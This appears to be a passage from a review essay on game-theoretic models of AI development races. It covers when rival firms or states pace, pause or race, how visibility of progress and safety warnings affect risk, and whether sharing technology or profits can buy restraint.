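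Racing stays stable up to the higher cutoff because neither firm can bring about pacing alone. A leader that slows to speed g against a rival that never slows loses (1 − g)α in profit growth, rather than (1 − g)(α − β), because its rival keeps advancing. It will slow only if the hazard it avoids is larger than that loss. Between the cutoffs, the firms are in something like an assurance game. In one of the paper's examples, a leader that slows while its rival keeps racing earns about 1.5% less than if it had raced throughout, though both firms would do better if both paced.

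Between the cutoffs, a grim trigger can also sustain pacing. It needs no separate condition on patience, because each firm sees the other's progress at once, so a cheat can't gain for a round before the other responds. But cooperation isn't necessarily safe, because if a firm's own progress is profitable enough, both firms can earn more by taking turns at risky development than by pacing.

### Hidden progress

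AI companies often have stronger systems internally than the ones they sell. Another version of the model therefore adds a lag before a firm's progress becomes visible and starts to earn money and create danger. A firm that breaks a pacing deal can then race unseen during the lag, and it keeps the lead it gains. When the hazard is below the lower cutoff, pacing is unstable with any lag. When the hazard is above the upper cutoff, pacing can survive any lag. If the hazard is between the cutoffs and never rises past the upper one, pacing survives only if the lag is short enough.

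The formulas give the following limits for the example above, with a discount rate of 15% a year and a constant hazard whenever the frontier is above the threshold. The middle column covers a different problem, where two level firms are already above the threshold and could both pause until safety catches up:

| Hazard per year | Longest pause both firms prefer to racing | Longest hidden lag at which pacing survives |
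|---|---|---|
| 4% | None | None |
| 5% | 1.0 years | 1.9 years |
| 6% | 1.8 years | 4.1 years |
| 8% | 3.1 years | 10.4 years |

The middle column is discouraging for an industry that has already gone well past the threshold of what safety work can handle. Firms that would willingly have stayed at that threshold will not wait five years to return to it, even when the hazard is 8% a year.

The lags in the last column depend on how much a lead is worth. If α is 0.5 and β is 0.4, joint growth is unchanged but getting ahead of the rival is worth more, and the longest lag at a 5% hazard falls from 1.9 years to about eight months. It would be shorter still if a hidden AI model could speed up its owner's research, which these calculations leave out. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that an outside evaluator working inside the company, such as METR, could shorten the actual lag. Their companion paper,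 *Racing to Ruin*, examines the speed of monitoring more closely.

The model's firms also know exactly where the safety threshold is and how dangerous it is to cross, which no real developer knows. But they care only about their own profits, and firms that cared about the harm to everyone else would slow down sooner.

### A race that someone wins

The race in Fudenberg and Koh's model never has a winner. Many people expect the real AI race to have one, and they disagree about whether rivals would slow down in that case.

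Tan (2026) argues in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* that self-interest alone would not make rivals slow down, however terrible the danger. In the model, two countries are close to AGI, and each must decide whether to deploy it first. Let V be the value of AGI, I the cost of deploying it, π the chance that it is safe and D the cost of a disaster to each country. If the winner takes everything, the country that deploys first expects πV − (1 − π)D − I. The other expects −(1 − π)D, because a disaster hits both, as in Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model. The difference is πV − I, which does not depend on D, so each country wants to be first whenever V exceeds I/π.

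Deploying AGI is better than having no AGI at all only when V exceeds (I + (1 − π)D)/π. Below that threshold is a range that Tan calls the "suicide region", where countries deploy a system that they expect to leave them worse off. If π is 0.8, I is 10 and D is 1,000, the region runs from 12.5 to 262.5. If D doubles, the upper end rises to 512.5 and the lower end stays at 12.5, so a worse disaster only makes the region larger.

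The algebra is right, but it compares being first with being second. It leaves out the case in which neither country deploys. If V is 100, being first is worth −130 and being second is worth −200. Suppose that two racing countries are equally likely to be first, and that a world without AGI is worth 0. The payoffs to one country are then:

| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 0 | −200 |
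| Race | −130 | −165 |

This is an assurance game, and Tan's result is its bad equilibrium, in which both countries race. If a country is certain its rival will race, the size of the disaster, D, cancels out of its decision, and it should race too. But if it sees at least a 21% chance that its rival will hold back, it should also hold back. If D doubles, a 10% chance is enough.

Tan recognises this difference, noting that Abraham and colleagues model the time before a race begins, whereas in the suicide region the race is under way and a country takes its rival's acceleration for granted. Tan also compares AGI with a nuclear standoff, in which a country that waits survives and a larger D does discourage a first strike. So Tan's doubts about voluntary pauses depend more on the assumption that the rival will accelerate than on D cancelling out. That assumption is reasonable for two countries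 that are months from AGI and cannot see each other's work, but much less reasonable for countries that still have time to set up inspections.

Tan makes a stronger point about parties that trust their own safety work more than their rival's. Suppose a country thinks its own AGI would be safe with probability 0.8 and its rival's with probability 0.7. It now loses 300 instead of 200 if it lets the rival go first. Tan calls the extra 100 a "saviour premium", and in this example it is large enough that the country would rather deploy a worthless AGI than let its rival deploy an AGI. In the table above, the country would now need a 40% chance that its rival is cooperative before holding back, up from 21%. Tan finds this reasoning in public statements by the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI. The premium grows with the severity of the disaster, so the people who fear AI most may be the most eager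 to build it first.

Tan proposes two remedies that change the payoffs. The first is a deposit that a developer forfeits if it deploys without a safety certificate. To make the developer as careful as society would want, the deposit would have to be twice D. Nobody could pay that when D is the cost of global ruin, but a smaller deposit would still help. The second is to give the loser a share of the prize, which would need to be 49% in the example.

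### How bad losing control would have to be

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) are more hopeful than Tan. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, they argue that a state could choose a moratorium on superintelligence purely out of self-interest if it thought losing control would be bad enough. In their model, each of two states either races, which carries a 15% risk of catastrophe if it wins, or pauses, which carries none. They measure the harm from losing control relative to the value of winning safely, which they set at 1. The results depend on that harm, how much better it is to win than to lose, how far apart the states are in the race, and how uncertain they are about what it takes to build superintelligence.

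Their formulas give two thresholds for evenly matched states. Above the lower threshold, a state pauses if its rival does, and above the higher one, it pauses regardless.

| | Cost at which a state pauses if its rival pauses | Cost at which it pauses even if its rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Winner takes all | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| Loser still gets 30% of the prize | 0.8 | 5.9 |
| Winner takes all, with twice the uncertainty | 0.8 | 2.2 |

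In the top row, a state will race if it thinks losing control would be less than 1.6 times as bad as winning would be good. Between 1.6 and 8.9, the states are in an assurance game, which Roussel and colleagues call the "Trust" world. Above 8.9, both pause even without trust. Anyone who takes extinction seriously would probably put the ratio well above 1.6, so the usual claim that states are bound to race looks weak in this model.

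A large gap between the states can also prevent a mutual pause. If the leader has an 88% chance of winning when both race or both pause, it will pause even against a racing rival once the cost exceeds about 1.4. The follower has less to lose, so it keeps racing against a paused leader until the cost exceeds about 3.6. At costs between those values, the leader pauses and the follower tries to overtake it.

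The thresholds are low largely because a state that pauses in the model can still win, only more slowly and with no risk. In *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a pause earns nothing and a lone racer always wins, so at the same 15% risk, mutual restraint is stable only if losing control is at least 5.7 times as bad as winning is good. The essay's version is closer to a real moratorium, which would stop both sides from building superintelligence while it lasted. The essay's author adds in the comments that if the danger is tiny and winning is better than losing is bad, both parties prefer an open race to mutual restraint, so they face no dilemma. But if even the loser's AI could cause a catastrophe, a high enough risk would make each side hold back whatever the other did.

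Roussel and colleagues believe that the perceived cost of losing control is rising. They cite open letters, opinion polls, the 2023 Bletchley summit and the government safety institutes that followed it. These are good evidence of concern among researchers and the public, but weaker evidence of concern among the leaders who would have to agree to a moratorium. Rendall and colleagues quote President Trump speaking only of the prize: "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" In the model, both states also hold the same view of the cost, and each chooses only once. In the RAND paper *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, Root (2026) adds risks that build up over time, such as misuse and proliferation, and likewise concludes that they could create conditions for cooperation.

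### Does a bigger prize mean a bigger danger?

All these models treat the prize and the danger as separate numbers, so a state can believe in a huge prize and a small danger. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that this combination makes little sense. A state has reason to race, they say, only if superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and if its rivals understand this. But if both are true, racing is dangerous in three ways:

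- **War.** A rival that expects to lose its nuclear deterrent has a reason to attack the project before it succeeds.
- **Loss of control.** A system that can defeat every army is the worst possible system to lose control of. It would also have to improve very suddenly to give one state such an advantage, which leaves little time to learn how to control it.
- **Concentration of power.** Whoever runs the system could overpower their own government as well as foreign ones.

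Katzke and Futerman consider three ways a state might race without risking war, and reject each. Its rivals might not understand what superintelligence means, but then they are not racing and the state does not need to beat them. The state might keep its project secret, but a project that large would be very hard to hide. Or its rivals might expect to win, but then the race is so close that nobody has time for safety.

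The danger of war is the most doubtful part of this argument. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine a nuclear power attacking another over an AI programme that looks harmless, especially while leaders regard superintelligence as science fiction. They think an attack would become much more likely if one side's AI were clearly improving itself very quickly. They also report James Fearon's view that countermeasures could protect nuclear weapons even from a superintelligence, but without a decisive advantage to win, there is also less reason to race. *The Manhattan Trap* does not apply to a government that races for a large economic lead and expects no decisive military one, because such a government can believe the prize is valuable without believing that its rivals will go to war over it.

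Because the race is then an assurance game, Katzke and Futerman think inspections could be "far from perfect" and still make restraint work. In their example, each state gets a payoff of 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and its rival gets 0. With these numbers, a state should hold back if it thinks the chance that its rival will do the same is more than about 11%.

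In another example from the same paper, holding back requires far more trust. The United States is about to build superintelligence and thinks it has a 10% chance of losing control of it. If it holds back, it sees a 20% chance that China will build superintelligence, and it regards Chinese dominance as no better than extinction. It therefore builds, because 10% is the lower risk. To hold back, it would need to be more than 90% sure that China would hold back too.

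The United States needs more confidence that China will hold back here because defeat is so much worse than racing, as it was when S fell to −7 in the earlier assurance game. The example also includes only the risk of losing control. If the risks of war and of a coup at home raised the danger of building from 10% to 30%, the same government would hold back, even though it still saw a 20% chance that China would go ahead.

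## Does it help to know how far ahead a rival is?

The models so far differ on whether rivals should be able to see each other's progress. Armstrong and colleagues concluded that a race gets more dangerous the more the teams know about each other's capabilities and their own. In Fudenberg and Koh's pacing model, however, firms find it easier to keep to a safe pace when neither can hide its progress. A developer could cite the first model as a reason to withhold its internal test results, or the second as a reason to publish them.

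The 2013 conclusion does not hold in every case. In one of the cases worked out earlier, the risk of disaster fell from 56% to 42% when teams could see everyone's capability instead of only their own. Later work explains when openness helps or does harm.

### A race with some luck in it

In the 2013 model, the team with the highest score always wins. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) gives the weaker side a chance. Each of two states has a capability between 0 and μ and chooses a safety level. As before, a state's performance is its capability minus its safety level. A state whose performance is d higher than its rival's wins with probability 1/(1 + exp(−md)).

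The number m measures how decisive the race is, meaning how much a small lead in performance raises the chance of winning. At m = 0 the race is a coin toss. A lead of 0.2 gives a 60% chance of winning at m = 2, 77% at m = 6 and 98% at m = 20. If m grows without limit, the best performer always wins and the model becomes the same as the 2013 model.

Emery-Xu and his co-authors associate low decisiveness with new fields, where nobody knows which approach will work, and high decisiveness with the last stages of a project or improvements to something that already exists. Their example is the atomic bomb. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium-235 needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and physicists in rival countries were still publishing key results on fission. By 1942 the American government could forecast fairly accurately how long the work would take. It then spent heavily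 to speed up the work, and tested the bomb in 1945 although some of its physicists still worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere.

When states learn each other's capabilities, some discover that they are far apart. The leader can then be more careful, and the follower has little hope of catching up. Others discover that they are evenly matched, and both cut safety to get ahead. Two equal states that know they are equal each choose a safety level of 2 / (m × enmity), capped at 1, where m is the decisiveness of the race, so they take fewer precautions as the race becomes more decisive.

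Solving the model with the paper's own settings (an enmity of 0.9 and a μ of 1.44) gives the following risks of disaster. The last three columns are averages over all the capabilities that the two states might have:

| Decisiveness (m) | Both know they are level | Both know one is ahead by 1 | Everyone knows both capabilities | Each knows only its own | Nobody knows either |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
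| 4 | 44% | 10% | 31% | 36% | 0% |
| 10 | 78% | 9% | 52% | 47% | 11% |
| No limit | 100% | 0% | 49% | 49% | 20% |

In the paper's simulation, when m is below 6, telling both states everything makes the race safer on average than leaving each to guess about the other, but when m is above 6, it makes the race more dangerous. With these settings, the risk is again the same either way when the best performer always wins.

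Knowing how far ahead a rival is helps or harms by only about five percentage points, much less than the effect of decisiveness. On average the race is safest when nobody knows either developer's capability, but developers can't choose this because they can't forget what they know about their own work.

This suggests that rivals should be open early in a race and discreet near the end, which is hard to do without knowing how near the end is. Frontier AI in 2026 has features of both stages. Developers build each model as an improved version of the last, which suggests high decisiveness, but nobody can say which improvement would produce superintelligence. It is clearer that the leading developers are close together, which is when openness is harmful.

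The paper supports its argument with four historical cases:

- **Level and public.** The Soviet Union launched the first satellite, Sputnik, in October 1957. The United States, which had let its own programme slip, hurried and launched one four months later.
- **Level and secret.** South Africa built six nuclear weapons in secret and set off no race with its rivals.
- **Far apart and public.** Most countries without nuclear weapons know how far behind they are, and accept a treaty that gives them civilian nuclear technology instead.
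- **Far apart and secret.** In the late 1950s the US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles, partly because the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, boasted that factories were turning them out "like sausages". The United States rushed to catch up. In 1961 it learned that it had 40 missiles and the Soviet Union had 4.

The missile case fits the theory only up to 1961. Knowing it was far ahead should have let the United States relax, but by 1965 it had more than 1,000 missiles. The cases were also chosen to illustrate the model, so they can't test it.

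If the danger depends on the loser's precautions as well as the winner's, the race in the model is more dangerous whatever the states know, because each state gets less of the benefit of its own care. This version may describe AI developers better than the basic one, since those that are behind still train and release powerful models.

### Seeing a rival stop

At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, whether he would support a pause if he knew every competitor would pause too. "I think so," he replied. Dario Amodei agreed that this would be better for the world, but added that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to reach. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) started from this exchange and asked what two such firms would need to know about each other.

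In this model, two firms advance at the same speed until they stop, and a firm that stops can never start again. While either firm is advancing, a disaster could end both firms' profits. Once both have stopped, the danger is over, and they keep earning from what they have built.

Suppose a firm's rival froze its technology today. Further progress would raise all the firm's future profits by some percentage, but it would also carry a hazard, the chance of losing them all. Progress is therefore worth the risk as long as it raises profits at a higher rate than the hazard. If the firm's own progress raises profits by 20% a year, and the hazard starts at 5% a year and itself grows by 20% a year, progress stops being worth the risk after 6.9 years.

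If the firms see each other's decisions at once, neither will go past that point. If both reach it and one stops, the other will stop too, because advancing against a rival that has stopped is no longer worthwhile. Each firm can work this out in advance, so each knows that it can end the race by stopping. If it carried on, the best it could hope for is that its rival had stopped, and even then it would do worse than by stopping itself. This reasoning is called backward induction, in which players work out the last move first. It also applies to larger numbers of firms, since each one that stops can count on the rest to follow.

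Seeing each other's progress limits how far rivals race, but the limit is still dangerous. Suppose a rival's progress lowers a firm's profit by 10% a year, so profits grow by only 10% a year when both advance. The firms would do best to stop together after 3.5 years, when the hazard reaches 10%, with a 22% chance of disaster by then. If they go on for 6.9 years, that chance rises to 53%.

The result also depends heavily on the assumption that stopping ends the danger. Fudenberg and Koh briefly consider the case where the technology stays as dangerous as it was when the firms stopped. Stopping then benefits a firm only by keeping the hazard from rising further, so a severe but steady hazard gives firms no reason to stop. With the numbers above, they would never stop. If the main danger comes from AI systems that companies have already built, seeing a rival stop may achieve little.

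### When the news arrives late

If a firm learns of its rival's stop only after a random delay, a firm that stops first loses ground to its rival during that delay. The danger also continues, because the rival is still advancing.

Let α be the rate at which a firm's own progress raises its profit, β the rate at which a rival's progress lowers it, and r the discount rate. The paper works this out for a constant hazard λ greater than α, so both firms would stop immediately if they could see each other. Endless racing becomes self-enforcing if the average delay is longer than (λ − α + β)/(rα). With the paper's illustrative values (λ = 1, α = 0.5, β = 0.25 and r = 0.1, read here as yearly rates), this threshold is 15 years. If λ is 0.6, it is seven years.

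If news about the rival is delayed beyond the limit, racing until disaster is one possible equilibrium, but there are others in which both firms stop. With a short enough delay, every equilibrium ends in a stop, but not immediately, because each firm would like the other to stop first. This overshoot shrinks to zero as the delay does.

These limits are generous, since even poor intelligence services would probably notice within seven years that a rival had shut down its largest AI project. Delay alone would therefore be a small problem.

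### When the rival might never stop

The bigger problem is not knowing whether a rival is rational. In the last version of the model, each firm thinks its rival may be irrational, in which case it will race whatever happens. Trust here means the probability that the rival is rational, not goodwill, since a rational rival stops only because stopping is in its own interest.

With low trust, no firm ever stops, because it would probably be stopping alone. With medium trust, two rational firms may both stop immediately or may race forever, but neither will stop first. With high trust, stopping first is worth the risk, so there is always some chance that at least one of two rational firms will stop.

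Faster news that a rival has stopped makes it easier to stop first, since a rational rival will follow sooner, but it can make it harder to stop together. A firm that is due to stop alongside its rival could instead keep going until it has proof that the rival has stopped. If proof takes three years, the firm runs the risk of disaster by itself for three years, so it does better to stop on time. If proof takes one year, waiting seems worth the risk. But both firms reason this way, so both keep waiting and neither stops.

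The paper's formulas and illustrative values give the trust that each kind of stop requires. The last column shows what happens if each firm thinks there is an 8.3% chance that its rival is rational:

| Average delay | Trust needed to stop together | Trust needed to stop first | Result at 8.3% trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 7.5% | 24% | Stopping together and endless racing are both stable |
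| 1 year | 12% | 11% | Only endless racing is stable |
| 6 months | 18% | 7.9% | Endless racing is no longer stable |

At this level of trust, the firms can no longer stop together once the average delay falls below about 2.3 years, and they have no reason to stop first until it falls below about seven months. Better monitoring therefore makes things worse if it shortens the delay to somewhere between those two points.

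The recovery at six months is also weaker than it appears in the table. The paper proves only that, in this case, the chance of two rational firms racing forever is below 90%. If each firm thought its rival was as likely to be rational as not, this limit would be 0.7%.

The percentages are low because the assumed hazard is very high. A hazard of 1 a year means a 63% chance of disaster in the first year, so stopping is worthwhile even if the rival is unlikely to stop too. With a hazard of 0.6 and a three-year delay, stopping together requires 38% trust instead of 7.5%. These figures are not suitable as targets for a real agreement. But the trap is plausible, and it suggests that governments with little trust in each other should agree on a common stopping date rather than rely on monitoring alone.

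### Capability and conduct

The models disagree mostly because they differ in what rivals learn about each other and whether they can still respond. In Armstrong's and Emery-Xu's models, the information is about how capable the rival is. Each side chooses its safety level only once, so the information can only change how much risk it is tempted to take. In *Racing to Ruin*, the information is about whether the rival is still advancing. This is useful because each side can respond to what the other does, so a firm has a reason to hold back if it knows its rival will see this and do the same.

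Information about rivals' conduct would be worthless in a race where everyone chooses once, since nobody could act on it. Emery-Xu and colleagues recognise this limit, noting that information plays a different role in continuing contests where agreements are possible, because states can then base their behaviour on what others do.

Seeing what a rival does helps only if the rival's behavior is worth copying. Players in Fernández Domingos and Han's experiment tended to take a risk after seeing their rival take one, so monitoring can spread risky behavior as well as caution.

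The two kinds of information also overlap. A company's test scores don't show whether it is behaving well if it has made no promises, but if it has promised to stay below a certain level, a score above that level proves a breach. This is why revealing internal progress helps in Fudenberg and Koh's pacing model, where firms have a safe pace to keep to.

### Should developers publish their internal scores?

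Without an agreement, a developer that publishes the scores of its unreleased models mostly shows its rivals how hard they need to work to compete. Close rivals would learn that they are close, which is the dangerous case in a decisive race.

Even a safety warning can lead a rival to speed up. *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026) models a company that finds proof of a dangerous capability in its own system and can warn the people who would defend against it. The warning contains no scores, but dangerous capabilities appear more often in advanced systems, so a rival can guess that the company is ahead.

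In Ding's numerical example, a company with such a finding has a 70% chance of being at an advanced stage, and the rival speeds up only if it thinks the chance is at least 60%. If companies had to publish every such finding, the rival would always speed up. When warnings are voluntary, advanced companies report 18% of their findings and less advanced companies report 28%, because advanced companies have more to lose. A warning is then weaker evidence of progress, and the rival speeds up after 61% of warnings.

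A confidential channel to the defenders helps a great deal, even if it reaches fewer of them. In the example, public warnings make the rival speed up 8% of the time instead of 61%, and the total reduction in accident risk is more than six times as large. If the rival reacted more than 8% of the time, advanced companies would all report in confidence. Public warnings would then come only from less advanced companies, and the rival would have no reason to react to them.

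Rewarding companies for issuing public warnings can backfire. In Ding's example, a large enough reward makes the rival speed up after every warning, and accidents become more likely than if nobody could warn. Without outside rewards, voluntary warnings always reduce the risk, because a company that only wants to prevent an accident won't issue a warning that makes one more likely.

It is unclear how often real companies react like this. In April 2026 Anthropic announced that its unreleased model Claude Mythos Preview had found serious flaws in widely used software. OpenAI expanded its own cybersecurity access programme soon afterwards, but Ding notes that the public record doesn't show whether the announcement was the cause. A case from mathematics provides better evidence. OpenAI reported that it began a targeted effort on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations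 of fluid flow, within days of hearing rumours of a breakthrough elsewhere.

Governments could receive the scores instead. *The Closing Window* (2026) proposes requiring developers to report their AI capabilities, incidents and stocks of hardware to their own governments, with legal protection for employees who expose wrongdoing. If officials kept the scores confidential, they could watch for danger without telling rival companies how close the race was, but reports to the US government would not reassure the Chinese government. The paper also warns that benchmarks often miss important capabilities and that scores are hard to translate into levels of risk.

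The answer would change if the parties agreed to hold back, because they would then need to know whether anyone had exceeded the agreed limit. Test scores would be part of the evidence. An inspector could reduce the harm by reporting only whether a model was above or below the limit, since an exact score would also show who was ahead. Even this would work only if developers tested their best models and did not deliberately lower the scores.

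### What if a developer reports that it has stopped a training run?

A report that a training run has stopped is closer to what rivals need because it is information about conduct. In *Racing to Ruin*, such a report persuades the other firm to stop because it is always true and the stop is permanent. A press release may be false or announce only a temporary stop. A company can save a half-trained model and resume work on it a week later, or halt one run while another continues in a different data centre.

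Fudenberg and Koh say that their cap on the race no longer applies if firms can resume racing after they stop. The threat to resume could support an earlier and safer stop, because each firm would know that cheating would restart the race. But the same threat could also keep both firms racing beyond the old cap. A temporary stop can still be useful, but rivals would have to keep checking that it held.

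A company that announces it has halted a training run because the model became dangerously capable shows restraint, but it also tells its rivals that it reached that capability first. By Ding's reasoning, some of them would speed up. It would be safer to let an inspector confirm that the company's chips were no longer training the model, without revealing what the model could do.

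## Can sharing technology or its gains buy restraint?

A leader that wants its rival to hold back can offer in return to share technology that the rival would otherwise have to develop itself, or to give the rival part of its gains.

### Trading discoveries for restraint

*The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) models the first kind of deal. The title refers to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which helps countries with civilian nuclear power and checks that they are not building bombs.

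In the model, two states decide in each period whether to fund AI research. Research may produce a useful discovery, and it may cause an accident that harms both states. Each discovery at the frontier has some chance of being transformative AI, a breakthrough that benefits the first state to reach it and harms the other in every later period.

Under the pact, the follower stops its research. Whenever the leader makes a discovery, it gives the follower an older one, so the gap between them stays the same. If the leader withholds a discovery or the follower does any research, both race from then on. The leader gains because it is certain to reach transformative AI first. The follower gets a growing stock of tested technology without doing the research itself, and accidents become rarer because only one state is experimenting.

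The pact enforces itself because the follower always stays close enough to rejoin the race. Cash payments may not have this effect. If the leader paid the follower to stop, each discovery would widen the gap until the follower was too far behind to race. The leader could then stop paying. The follower would foresee this and rejoin the race while it still had a chance. The leader would foresee that and stop paying even earlier, so the deal would fail from the start. A single large payment fails too, since the follower can take the money and race anyway. Regular payments can still work in some cases, such as when discoveries are so rare that the payments would last a very long time.

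### Too close or too far apart

The pact depends on how far apart the rivals are. In one of Stafford and Trager's examples, it works only if the follower is exactly two discoveries behind. The middle column below is calculated from the settings of that example:

| Discoveries behind | Follower's chance of winning an open race | Who refuses the pact |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35% | The follower |
| 2 | 24% | Nobody |
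| 3 | 17% | The leader |
| 4 | 12% | The leader |

A leader can trade its discoveries for a follower's agreement to stop racing only when the gap between them is moderate, which Stafford and Trager call the Goldilocks effect. A follower one discovery behind has too good a chance of winning to give up, while a follower three behind is so little threat that the leader would rather keep its discoveries to itself. The effect appears when ordinary AI discoveries are fairly valuable. If they are worth little, a follower that is far behind will accept the pact or give up anyway, and if they are worth a great deal, the two sides won't reach a pact at any gap.

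Higher stakes can make the pact easier to reach. In the example, the harm to a state from losing the race is four times its research spending in each period. If the harm only equals research spending, the leader refuses to share, however large or small its lead, because it has less reason to share in return for certain victory.

The leading American and Chinese developers were only months apart in late 2026. The model measures a lead in discoveries, and nobody can convert months into that measure. Still, a rival that close looks more like the follower that refuses to exercise restraint in exchange for shared technology or gains.

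The pact can hold even if the leader can't detect cheating. A follower could research in secret, trying to overtake the leader while still receiving its technology, but it may have no reason to do so when transformative AI is far off or accidents are likely and very harmful. This is less reassuring near the end of a race, when a secret project could soon succeed. The leader might also hide its discoveries, so the pact could instead require it to share one at fixed intervals. But a leader that was unlucky and had discovered nothing would then appear to be cheating, and the deal could collapse.

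A bigger limitation is that only the follower holds back. The leader keeps researching at the same rate, and the model leaves out the danger of losing control of transformative AI. Without a competitor, the leader would have less reason to cut safety, but the pact would not require it to be careful.

### The nuclear precedent

Stafford and Trager's main historical case is the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968. By the end of 1966, the United States and the Soviet Union had agreed that the treaty should stop nuclear weapons technology from spreading. Countries without nuclear weapons objected to a permanent division between themselves and the countries that had them. The superpowers revised the draft, and the final treaty protects access to civilian nuclear technology and commits its members to exchange it.

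About 40 countries could build nuclear weapons, but only nine have them. Scholars dispute how much the bargain contributed to this restraint. The historian Dane Swango argues that the United States did not consider itself committed to helping countries that gave up nuclear weapons. Several studies find that countries receiving civilian nuclear help are more likely to seek weapons, although one of them also finds that joining the treaty makes a weapons programme less likely. Some countries were also protected by an ally's nuclear weapons, which made it easier to go without their own.

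The comparison with AI is weakest in what the follower gives up. In 1968 everyone knew what nuclear weapons could do, and five countries already had them. An AI follower would have to let its rival be the first to build something whose power nobody knows.

Civilian technology can also help a country arm. Camacho, Garfinkel and colleagues (2025), in *Geopolitical Frictions and Technology Transfers*, model two countries that each divide their productive capacity between arms and consumer goods. Each country consumes its own goods in peace, but in a conflict they fight over all the goods, and each gets a share equal to its share of the arms.

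Suppose that the leader has a capacity of 100, the follower has 10, and the chance of conflict is 50%. The formulas then give the following results:

| Follower's capacity after the transfer | Share it spends on arms | Leader's expected payoff |
|---|---|---|
| 10 (no transfer) | 100% | 68 |
| 30 | 54% | 66 |
| 100 | 25% | 75 |

A small transfer hurts the leader because the follower uses much of it for arms. A large one helps the leader because the follower produces many more goods, though a follower may be unable to absorb that much technology. The paper concludes that leaders are more likely to block transfers when the gap is large, conflict is likely and the follower absorbs technology poorly. International patents from 1995 to 2018 fit this pattern, although patents are only a rough measure of technology transfer. China can absorb advanced AI technology very well, which favours sharing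 in this model, but the model does not include a decisive weapon that could end the contest.

### The frustrated follower

A follower that gets no deal may deploy its technology before it knows how to make it safe. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) examines when this happens. In each period, each of two states can wait and learn more, or deploy any version of a technology that it knows how to build. More capable versions are more likely to win the contest but more likely to cause a disaster. A state that learns enough can deploy the technology with no risk. Winning is worth 0, a disaster is worth −1 to both states, and losing is worth −e, where e is again enmity.

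Suppose, in a simplified case, that the follower will certainly lose if it waits. If it deploys now, it has a 39% chance of winning, an 11% chance of causing a disaster and a 50% chance of changing nothing, in which case it still loses. If winning is worth 0, losing −e and a disaster −1, then waiting is worth −e and deploying is worth −0.11 − 0.5e, so the follower should deploy if e is above 0.22. If its technology is weaker, with only a 14% chance of winning and the same chance of disaster, e must be above 0.44.

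The dangerous follower is therefore both hostile and capable. Its recklessness can make the leader reckless too, because the leader may deploy early to win before the follower causes a disaster. In their experiment, Fernández Domingos and Han found weak evidence that players who were behind tended to take more risks.

If a hostile, capable follower catches up, it may become more careful, because it can build an equally powerful version of the technology that it understands better. In one of the paper's examples, this lowers the risk of disaster from 11% to 1% per attempt. Helping such a follower catch up could make both states safer. But the same help could be harmful if the follower was not very hostile, or was too far behind to try deploying anything, because it might start deploying risky technology once it caught up. A leader would have to judge its rival's hostility correctly before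 deciding what to share.

### Sharing the winnings

Rivals could share the winner's earnings instead of technology. In 2020 Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues proposed a windfall clause, under which AI companies would promise to donate much of any extremely large future profits to good causes. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* adds this promise to Armstrong's model, in which companies cut safety to finish first.

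Take the earlier example of two companies with an enmity of 1 and a leader that is 0.3 ahead and can keep a safety level of only 0.3. Now suppose that both companies promise to donate part of the prize, and that each values donated money at 60% of its own profits, whichever company donates it:

| Share promised | Value of winning safely | Value of losing to a safe winner | Leader's safety | Leader's expected payoff |
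|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 50% | 0.80 | 0.30 | 0.48 | 0.38 |
| 80% | 0.68 | 0.48 | 1 | 0.68 |

The promise to share the gains makes winning less valuable and losing less bad, so the follower has less reason to take risks and the leader can take more care. Although the leader gives away most of the prize, its expected payoff more than doubles because disaster is no longer likely.

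The clause makes companies safer only if they care about where the donated money goes. A leader already far enough ahead to be completely safe would lose by joining.

The paper suggests a commitment that takes effect only if every competitor signs, so no company gives up anything alone. It finds that companies would usually still prefer this commitment to none after learning who was ahead, though the leader would want to promise less. Once a company has won, however, it would do better to keep the money, and the paper notes that it might be powerful enough to disrupt any legal proceedings. The promise therefore falls due when it is hardest to enforce, whereas the technology pact benefits the follower while the race is still under way.

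*A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* (2026) instead proposes a voluntary scheme that would use surplus from the race to pay for faster safety research, which would shrink the range of conditions under which countries deploy AGI at an expected loss. Rivals could also own shares in each other, as Bostrom suggests in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017). That might suit companies subject to the same courts, but it would do little for governments.

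### Can rivals share safety without sharing capability?

Bostrom distinguishes between sharing safety knowledge, which makes a given system less likely to cause harm, and sharing capability knowledge, which makes systems more powerful. He argues that if developers publish their algorithms and code, more of them can compete at the frontier, and the leader loses the option of pausing. If the leader needed six more months to make a finished system controllable, a less careful rival could overtake it in that time. Bostrom therefore favours openness about safety techniques, provided that it doesn't reveal too much else.

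That condition is hard to meet. Training models on human feedback, for example, helps make them behave as people want, but it also makes them much better products. Safety tests can also reveal secrets. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) warns that work on whether models can help make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons could leak sensitive security information. And a rival may not use what it receives. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) considers whether an agreement could address this by committing the follower to use the leader's safety research.

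Even a pure safety advance can do harm if it encourages states to deploy something they would otherwise have left alone. Stafford and colleagues call this risk compensation. In one of their examples, enmity is 0.3 and one state is ahead. Solving the model with their settings gives these results:

| Risk of disaster each time a state deploys its most capable version | What the states do | Overall risk of disaster |
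|---|---|---|
| 21% | Wait, then deploy a weaker version if they draw level | 4% |
| 16% | Deploy their most capable versions immediately | 17% |
| 6% | Deploy their most capable versions immediately | 6% |

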